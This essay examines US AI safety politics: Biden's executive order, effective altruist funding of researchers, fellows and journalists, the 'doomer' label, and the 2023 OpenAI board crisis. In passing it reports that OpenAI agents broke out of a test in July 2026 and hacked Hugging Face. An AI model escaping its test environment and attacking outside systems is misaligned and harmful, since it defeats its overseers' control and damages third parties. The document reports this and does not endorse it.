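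The order left one possible way for the government to use a defence law to make companies report bias tests. Companies had to report the results of "relevant" red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and the order's definition of red-teaming included discriminatory outputs, so NIST could have put bias tests into that guidance. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and, more vaguely, the use of software "to influence real or virtual events". A suspicious reader could take the last item to mean disinformation. But the draft guidance that the AI Safety Institute published in July 2024 concentrated on deliberate misuse, such as weapons development and cyberattacks, and bias tests did not become a requirement for building a large model.

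The Trump administration later separated some of the safety work from the parts of Biden's policy it considered ideological. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025), so they could have kept the parts they liked. In its AI plan that July, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. The same plan had NIST's testing centre evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Officials who objected to the ideology could therefore remove it with a one-sentence instruction and continue testing. The plan did not restore compulsory reporting, which suggests they had some other objection to it.

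Critics also raised objections that did not depend on section 7. Some said that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to keep factories supplying the military, and that using it to demand paperwork from software companies stretched it too far. Some thought that counting computing operations was a poor way to identify danger, and some disliked the role in the drafting of the RAND Corporation, a research group with effective altruist funding.

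Landau-Taylor, for example, separates the two camps and rejects both. He thinks that people who worry about bias and misinformation want to censor chatbots, but his case against catastrophic-risk policy is unrelated to speech. He argues that nobody can know whether a delay would help, because nobody can say when an AI far smarter than people will arrive. If American institutions are getting worse, he adds, a delay could leave the problem to a less competent government. He also expects that a government convinced of AI's importance would start a military programme rather than stop development. Many researchers would answer that they want the time for technical work, which accumulates however badly the country is run. This disagreement is substantive, and an executive order concerned purely with defence would have provoked it too.

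### Two imperfect comparisons

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Musk supported, dealt with catastrophic harm from the largest AI models and had no rules on bias or misinformation. Investors and several Democrats in Congress still fought it hard, so a safety bill can draw fierce attacks without including those issues. But the bill appeared after Biden's order, when the word "safety" already had its associations, and its opponents complained far more about innovation and effective altruism than about censorship. Their reaction in a Democratic-run state is weak evidence of how Republicans in Washington would have received a narrow federal measure.

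The AI Safety Institute is a closer comparison. It worked mainly on national security risks, yet the Commerce Department removed "Safety" from its name in June 2025. The renaming doesn't prove that a narrow focus offered no protection, because the institute was never a clear case of narrow work. NIST had created it to carry on a broad order and had published a list that included both weapons and disinformation. The administration kept the testing and dropped the word, as one would expect if grouping these issues together had discredited the term "safety" but not the testing itself.

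No Congress considered two similar federal proposals, one with equity provisions and one without, so the bundling argument can't be properly tested. The evidence best fits a modest version of it, in which Biden's documents made it plausible in Washington to call AI safety "censorship" or "woke," but many of the people who did so would have opposed rules for AI developers anyway.

### The pause letter and "TESCREAL"

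Many people in AI ethics and catastrophic-risk work strongly dislike each other, which is hard to reconcile with some critics' view that they belong to one movement. The dispute became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, both signed it.

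The letter's first citation was to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued that large language models absorb the prejudices of their training text and produce fluent language without understanding it. Within days the four published a reply. They objected that the letter used their work to support fears about imaginary digital minds, which distracted from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They called the longtermism behind the letter a dangerous ideology.

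They did agree with one of its proposals, watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. Seven months after the two camps had agreed on content labelling, Biden's drafters put it under safety. The pause letter had also combined concerns about speech and safety, asking whether people should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" a few lines before it asked about losing control of civilisation. A reader who already suspected that AI safety was about policing speech could have found support in the letter without opening a government document.

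Gebru went further in a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and together drive the race to build an AI that can do anything a person can. Gebru and Torres include both people who warn about such an AI and people who can't wait for it, because both groups think its arrival and a grand future in space matter most. They would prefer systems with a defined purpose that engineers can test them against.

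Their evidence of overlap is good, since the same donors, conferences and online forums recur in the history of several of these movements. But these ties don't support all the conclusions they draw from them. Disreputable origins don't make an idea false, and an effective altruist who campaigns to ban the technology disagrees with an investor who wants it next year on the question that matters most for policy.

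The method also resembles Andreessen's, in that each side groups catastrophic-risk researchers with its own opponents. Andreessen treats AI ethics and existential risk together as enemies of technology, while Gebru and Torres group existential risk with enthusiasts like him. He apparently enjoyed this, and for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" online.

This hostility is strong evidence that the two fields are not one project with one motive, but much weaker evidence that the Biden administration didn't take ideas from both, since a single executive order can include ideas from groups that despise each other.

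## The charge that effective altruism built AI safety policy

Even someone who accepts that AI ethics and catastrophic-risk work are separate fields can object that a handful of very rich people with one philosophy fund the researchers who estimate catastrophic risk, the advocates who publicise it, the fellows who advise Congress about it and some of the journalists who cover it. A senator may hear the same warning from a think tank, a hearing witness, an adviser in her own office and a newspaper, all funded partly by one foundation. She will mistake this for wide agreement.

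The charge that effective altruism built AI safety policy holds only if the money came from a few people and reached people who influence policy. The money must also have changed what those people said, or made them numerous enough for Washington to notice. Many critics also conclude that the danger itself is invented, which needs a separate argument.

### Where the money comes from

Most of the philanthropic money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give it mainly through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, dates the foundation's AI programme to 2016 and, citing the foundation's own records, puts its AI risk grants at $330 million by 2023. The grants funded conferences, university research, training for young researchers and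 the launch of new organisations.

Critics more often say that the foundation gave AI safety $336 million, the figure in AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) traces the figure to an unofficial count on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. By that count, it was about 12 percent of the $2.8 billion the foundation had given to all causes.

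Both totals are now too low. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient has kept making large grants, including $36 million to Redwood Research. Redwood is a nonprofit that helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient also makes unpublished grants, which *AI safety funder bulletin*, a forum guide to donors, could not count.

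Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is another long-standing donor. He reported funding about $44 million in grants in 2023, not all of it for AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that he and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic.

Critics are right that a few people supply most of the charitable money for AI safety, but companies and governments also pay for much of the field. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the body that became its AI Safety Institute.

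### Advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that the foundation supports. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists where fellows worked. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to plan AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or related issues. Richard Blumenthal, a leading advocate of licences for AI developers, had one who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Rounds and Young are Republicans, so the programme placed fellows with both parties.

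Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and says it doesn't direct its fellows' work. Outside groups have paid for science fellows in Congress since 1973, and around the time of the Politico story, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for a separate set of AI fellows in the Senate. But if a fellow is the only person in a senator's office who understands AI, the fellow will largely decide which experts the senator hears from. A foundation with strong views on extinction risk paid to put the fellow there, and the senator's constituents probably don't know it.

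The best evidence of influence on policy concerns the RAND Corporation and Biden's executive order. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, RAND's president, demanding an account of its role in the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, the safety provisions. A RAND spokesperson had said that the group only made initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had given Congress a few weeks before Biden signed it.

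Cruz said Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI and other emerging technology. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, from March 2024, puts the figure at $25 million. Either sum is large for one line of research but small for an organisation that takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from the federal government. RAND also had its own reasons to be interested in the subject. It began as an adviser to the Air Force, and it was studying how nuclear weapons might kill millions of people decades before effective altruism existed.

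Cruz's letter is much weaker where he tried to connect all this with censorship. He cited Department of Homeland Security funding for RAND to study disinformation, and a paper by two RAND researchers suggesting rules for how AI platforms moderate content. RAND has well over a thousand staff, and he gave no evidence that Open Philanthropy had any part in either project. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", and wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, though Matheny had left it nine months earlier.

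Matheny had taken a similar route. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million, nearly all its funding, from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, who helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reconstructs this from government records. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan while he worked in the White House, but the government reimbursed it every month, so Moskovitz's money did not pay for his work there. Buchanan told the *Examiner* that he answered only to Biden and his senior staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law that allowed this arrangement. The article concedes that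 donors often support people who already agree with them.

People at the foundation have been fairly open about their influence. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, listed what he considered real progress, including the chip controls, government AI safety institutes and the companies' own safety policies. He credited "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He was defending unglamorous work against people who prefer public campaigns, but a critic could quote the sentence as an admission of influence.

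The claim about journalists rests mainly on Tarbell, a nonprofit that places reporters in newsrooms for up to two years and pays their salaries. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* lists fellows at Bloomberg, NBC News, TIME and The Guardian, notes that Open Philanthropy supplies much of the money, and calls the arrangement a "stenographer pipeline". The placements are real, but showing that the fellows are stenographers would require comparing their stories with those of colleagues on the same beat. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* is a counterexample. It describes Anthropic's ties to EA in some detail, including the marriage of its president, Daniela Amodei, to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

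### Sam Bankman-Fried

As a student at MIT, Sam Bankman-Fried met William MacAskill, who told him he might do more good by getting rich and giving the money away than by working for a charity. He founded FTX in 2019 and was soon one of the youngest billionaires in the world. In February 2022 his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser, and said it hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to preventing pandemics, reducing AI risk and other longtermist causes.

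Bankman-Fried also spent heavily on politics. A group he financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former CSET researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon on a platform of preventing pandemics and lost the Democratic primary. That same spring, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues invested $500 million in Anthropic for a stake of roughly 8 percent.

In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX couldn't pay because billions of dollars had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Prosecutors argued that customers' money had paid for Bankman-Fried's investments and donations. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year after the collapse, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, describes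 this as a hard blow to the movement's reputation. The charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to return about $27 million, and in 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold all its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. Bankman-Fried has funded no AI research since 2022.

The scandal did lasting damage to effective altruism's reputation. Before it, a congressional aide who had heard of effective altruists probably thought of them as rich, earnest people who worried about pandemics. Afterwards, the name suggested fraud excused by moral claims. The New Republic argues that this was no accident, because longtermism lets the rich treat their own wealth as a step towards a better future. Bankman-Fried told a journalist after the collapse that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. Many effective altruists dislike how rich donors use the movement,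 but its leaders had trusted him and accepted his money, so the scandal also hurt their reputation for good judgment.

Many people stopped using the effective altruist label. Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that she would rather "emphasise the ideas", and Anthropic's leaders now distance themselves from it. Critics took this as concealment and began to look for other signs of membership. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a report for the State Department, insisted that he was not an effective altruist. The Daily Beast countered that he had spent years on LessWrong and had once worked with Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. That history is reasonable evidence of sympathy, but if critics trust old forum posts over a denial, hardly anyone in the field can show that they aren't an effective altruist.

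### Mapping the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, has spent years cataloguing organisations that work on existential risk from AI. She has found hundreds and traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Roytburg reported that she puts the donors' combined spending at more than $1 billion and calls the result "top down" rather than grassroots. Weiss-Blatt is also a participant in the argument. *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) attacks a documentary for setting Yudkowsky beside a distinguished computer scientist, arguing that the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side.

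David Sacks cited her work in November 2025 when he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. His phrase resembles "censorship industrial complex", used two years earlier. Both phrases describe many loosely connected groups as a single operation. The Washington Examiner published investigations of a government fellowship programme and a media fellowship programme in the same fortnight.

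The $1 billion figure is about right as a sum of gifts over a decade, but it is badly misleading as the budget of what Sacks called a propaganda campaign. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million. Adding the $336 million from Open Philanthropy brings the total to almost exactly $1 billion. Buterin's single gift is about two-thirds of that total, and the institute spent only a fraction of it in the next few years. Much of Open Philanthropy's share went to technical research and training.

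A newer, larger figure is less reliable. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claims that the network has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Moskovitz and Tuna have given away a little over $4 billion in their lives, and Forbes India reports that the largest share went to global health, so the $5.9 billion probably includes a lot of spending on things like malaria nets. The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's estimate of what Anthropic's seven founders would owe to charity in general if the company went public at its February 2026 valuation and they kept their promise to donate 80 percent of their wealth.

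Sacks also offered evidence that the money had worked. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI did more good than harm, against 39 percent of Americans. But in the same international survey, the figure was 40 percent for Canadians and 36 percent for the Dutch. Sacks's argument does not explain why the Dutch, whom American foundations have barely tried to persuade, are gloomier than Americans. The Chinese result is also hard to interpret because the government promotes AI and controls the press.

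Interest in such maps grew after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, published in DataRepublican, a right-wing blogger recalls how X users traced the funding behind calls for a slowdown and kept finding effective altruism.

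The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the boldest claim, that a "premeditated effort" exploited Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack. It shows that two nonprofits with EA connections helped organise an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in July. Some of the links it cites are weaker than others. One organiser had an account on the movement's forum and spoke at its conference, which is relevant. The article also notes that he worked from 2024 for a charity that got $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund had shut down in 2022. It counts another organiser's job at an institute that promotes technological progress as a further tie. The organisers also couldn't easily have made 1,300 well-paid people sign a request to slow down their own industry.

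The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks Coxon's announcement was part of a planned media strategy too. But in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he accepts that Coxon means what he says and was worried about AI before he worked at either OpenAI or Anthropic, which would mean that Coxon wasn't paid to hold his opinion.

### How partisan the movement is

Republicans have good reason to think that most effective altruists vote against them. In the 2024 survey, 70 percent of members leaned left, and in the movement's own surveys only a few percent of respondents place themselves on the right. Moskovitz pledged $20 million to defeat Trump in 2016, and the Bull Moose Project claims that 99.8 percent of the candidates the network has supported are Democrats.

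Such a group will probably be too relaxed about some costs of regulation and too quick to trust the agencies that enforce it. Its politics are a weaker guide to what it wants from AI. Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists in which 61 percent would have put the movement's resources into relieving present suffering and only 35 percent into long-term causes, which included AI safety. Singer adds that concern about AI has grown a good deal since. The chip controls that Buchanan worked on were at least as hawkish towards China as anything Republicans were proposing.

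### From funding to falsity

A paid warning can be worthless as evidence, but the payment isn't evidence against the danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. An honest research group would report serious danger 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. Its warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so the reader's estimate should rise to 25 percent. Now suppose the group's donor won't accept any other answer, and the group would report danger 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger were real. The warning then provides no information, so the reader's estimate should stay at 10 percent unless an argument about AI itself gives a reason to lower it.

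Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

The calculation also supports part of the charge. If ten institutes depend on one donor, a senator should treat their views as closer to one independent opinion than to ten. This is a strong argument for disclosing funding. With little effort, a congressional office could state publicly who pays each of its fellows, and a think tank could name its funders when it testifies.

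Donors can also distort a field without corrupting anybody. If a foundation funds people who already take the risk of extinction seriously, each of them may be sincere, but a researcher who studied the question and decided the risk was tiny gets no grant and no office in Washington. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Open Philanthropy made some effort against this, though a small one compared with several hundred million dollars in grants. In 2023 it ran an essay contest for arguments that might change its mind, and the two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to essays that gave reasons to worry less. One argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI soon. The other criticized a popular argument that AI systems will suddenly escape control.

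Some people who warn about AI do not depend on the donors. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably take control eventually. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left a well-paid job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the danger. Yoshua Bengio raised the alarm the same year, but he now runs a nonprofit that has taken money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. In May 2023 hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, but most signatories did not depend on the foundation. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model that had done badly in the company's own safety tests, a decision that benefited no philanthropist.

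Polls are weaker evidence against a manufactured panic than people on the safety side tend to assume, because a successful propaganda campaign of the kind Sacks alleges would also produce widespread concern. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026 that Singer cites, 66 percent of Americans agreed that AI development should slow down. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, from thezvi's newsletter, which is sympathetic to the warnings, quotes the Democratic pollster David Shor's finding that 64 percent of voters thought AI could well threaten humanity's survival. The specific things people worry about are better evidence. In Shor's poll, 80 percent expected widespread job losses, and Adelstein points out that most people's fears concern work, cheating and bias, which are not the subjects on which these donors have spent most. AI as a whole also ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance, lower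 than one would expect after a billion-dollar campaign.

Effective altruist money made the AI safety movement larger, better organised and much more visible in Washington than it would have been. It did not create the concern about AI's dangers, and critics who think that concern is mistaken still have to explain why.

### Critics on the left, and the movement's answer

Left-wing critics often cite the same facts about money but accuse effective altruists of nearly the opposite offence. Lazzaro reports a fear that the fellows would draw Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would "tie the hands of tech firms" now. AlgorithmWatch similarly criticises how funders divide their resources. Salon (2024) argues that many of those who warn of extinction are among the industry's biggest champions. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is a fair example. Moskovitz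 defends the grant by arguing that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* blames CSET for turning AI into an arms race. Trump's allies say effective altruists would let China win that race. The same network could conceivably do both, by slowing American companies while denying chips to Chinese ones, but critics who make one accusation rarely mention the other.

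Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial reprinted from The Economist, complains that opponents of AI doomerism find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball". Its own objection is that people who believe they act for trillions of future lives may come to think only they can be trusted with AI. This is a criticism of the idea itself, so it would apply even if the money came from many small donors.

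The movement began to answer more publicly in the autumn of 2026, after the Pentagon had posted slogans against it and a hostile memo had circulated in the White House. Peter Singer replied that he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised effective altruists for dwelling on extinction. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", because global health has received much more money for years, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The grants support his claim. Coefficient's largest ever, made in August 2026, pays for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But this doesn't answer the charge that AI safety depends on effective altruists, because the movement could spend most of its money on malaria and still dominate a much smaller field.

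The two causes are also financially connected. The Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it will receive part of the value of Coefficient's holdings in AI companies. Moskovitz's Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million in late 2025, is in a nonprofit vehicle, and any large profit is supposed to go to philanthropy. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends heavily on AI. If so, an industry-wide slowdown would shrink the money for both malaria nets and AI safety, although rules that held back only Anthropic's rivals could increase it.

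## "Doomer": the label and the OpenAI board crisis

Many people who warn about AI aren't effective altruists, and some who look like effective altruists deny it. Critics often prefer the word "doomer" because they can apply it to anyone who sounds worried enough, without checking whether effective altruists fund them. The label became damaging in Silicon Valley partly because OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days.

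### From peak oil to p(doom)

In the mid-2000s, some people on internet forums about peak oil (the point at which world oil production starts to fall) called themselves doomers. They expected society to collapse but disagreed about whether to prepare for it or resign themselves to it. In 2018, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, turned the doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had stopped trying. Around 2020, the climate scientist Michael Mann attacked "doomist" writing about global warming. He thought telling people it was too late would lead to the same inaction as telling them there was no problem.

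Mann's complaint doesn't apply very well to AI. Most people whom critics call AI doomers campaign or do research because they think the outcome can still change, and their opponents accuse them of wanting to do far too much.

Worried researchers also use their own term, "p(doom)", for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A commenter on LessWrong apparently coined it in 2009, and few outsiders had heard of it until 2023. In a survey that year, AI researchers estimated the chance that, within a century, AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 14.4 percent.

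Estimates of p(doom) are hard to compare because people rarely agree on what counts as doom or over what period. Lists of them give 50 percent for Paul Christiano, who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute. That was roughly his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20 percent.

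"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is the insult favoured by effective accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Four pseudonymous writers launched their movement in a May 2022 newsletter. Its name, shortened to "e/acc", parodies effective altruism. In December 2023 Forbes identified the best known of the four, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Verdon argues from thermodynamics that the universe tends towards disorder, that life speeds this up by consuming energy, and that civilisation should therefore consume as much as it can. Supporters need not accept this argument to share the movement's political view that competition among many AI systems will protect people better than a regulator would. Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. By the end of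 2023 Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, was warning a defence conference against the movement, saying "You can't break things when you are talking about AI".

### Four beliefs under one word

Calling someone a doomer may mean that they think an AI catastrophe is likely, think it is near, want AI development to pause, or want modest rules such as safety testing before release. A person can hold any one of these views without the others. For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent may want testing but think a pause is absurd, while someone who puts it at 95 percent may think testing is a waste of time.

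| Person | Chance of catastrophe | Is very powerful AI near? | Pause or slowdown | Testing and similar rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95 percent | Possibly; he won't give a date | Wants an international halt | Thinks they fall far short |
| Dario Amodei | 25 percent | Yes | Didn't sign the 2023 pause letter; asked for a slower pace in 2026 | For |
| Elon Musk | About 20 percent | Yes | Signed the letter, then launched xAI four months later | Backed SB 1047 |
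| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | A few percent at most | No | Signed the letter | Wants a federal AI agency |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Under 0.01 percent | Not with current methods | Against | For products, but not for research |

Marcus fits the label worst. He has argued for years that language models are overrated, and he signed the pause letter largely because he thinks unreliable systems can do harm without being very intelligent. Musk holds most of the beliefs that critics call doomerism, yet he runs an AI company. In April 2026 he told a jury that AI could make everyone prosperous "but it could also kill us all" (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*).

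Campaign groups also disagree about what to ask for. Some want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, while others mainly want the public to pay attention, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, made a paid video with one of the groups and told the paper that he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was "silly". Yet political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump call the whole safety community "doomers". Voters who have heard Yudkowsky described as a crank may then assume that a bill requiring safety tests came from people like him.

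### Five days in November

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a company. Its directors had a duty to make sure advanced AI benefited humanity, even at the expense of investors. Three directors left that year and were not replaced, leaving six. Altman, the chief executive, sat on the board with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

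Toner and McCauley had clear ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which also supplied most of her employer's funding. She joined the board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky gave up the seat he had taken when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. McCauley had been a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. D'Angelo sat on the board of Dustin Moskovitz's software company, but neither he nor Sutskever was known as an effective altruist.

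On Friday 17 November, these four dismissed Altman over a video call, about half an hour before they told the public. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening.

Over the weekend, investors began pressing for Altman's return. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who had put his p(doom) between 5 and 50 percent and had said that AI development should slow down. They also approached Amodei about a possible merger of OpenAI with Anthropic, but he refused.

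On Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too, and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Many of the staff were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion was in doubt.

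Altman was chief executive again by 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman initially had no board seat and agreed to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. The lawyers blamed Altman's firing on a breakdown of trust between him and the directors, and found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had commissioned the inquiry and wrote the summary itself. It never published a full report, and according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation the lawyers never wrote one, so outsiders can't check either conclusion.

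### Was it an effective altruist coup?

That November, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the world's progress towards the benefits of AI. Others called the firing a coup by people so afraid of AI that they would rather wreck the leading company than let it continue.

There is some evidence for this. A month before the firing, Toner had published a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Altman complained to her about it. During the crisis, executives told the board it was about to destroy the company. According to The New York Times, Toner answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Her reply was a defensible reading of OpenAI's charter, but few directors would have said it, and investors were understandably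 appalled. The choice of Shear and the approach to Amodei also suggest that the directors wanted someone more cautious in charge.

Toner and McCauley held two of the board's six votes, so they couldn't have removed Altman without D'Angelo and Sutskever. Shear said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and he would have had good reason to say so if they had.

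Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity to a business later produced sworn accounts of the firing. Toner testified that the complaints began with Sutskever and that the decision had no single cause, according to AP (2026). She described a pattern in Altman's behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that Sutskever had spent months collecting evidence. In his memo to the outside directors, quoted in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he accused Altman of "lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He testified that the outside directors had asked him for supporting screenshots. Most of these came from Murati.

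Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and would tell one person the opposite of what he had told another. She still wanted him to stay, and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal because she feared the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. McCauley testified that Altman had told the directors that an internal safety board had reviewed three versions of ChatGPT, when it had reviewed only one (Courthouse News, *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip that board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Altman denies being dishonest. Asked in court whether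 he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

These witnesses aren't neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that led to them losing their board seats, and Murati now runs a competing company. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it wasn't deciding whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

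The testimony fits a dispute about honesty much better than a plot to stop AI. OpenAI's statement that safety played no part also seems oversimplified, because a director who is supposed to prevent a disaster will take a false report about a safety review very seriously. Effective altruism may have made Toner and McCauley more willing to risk the company, but it doesn't explain why Sutskever and Murati gathered the evidence.

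### Why the story spread

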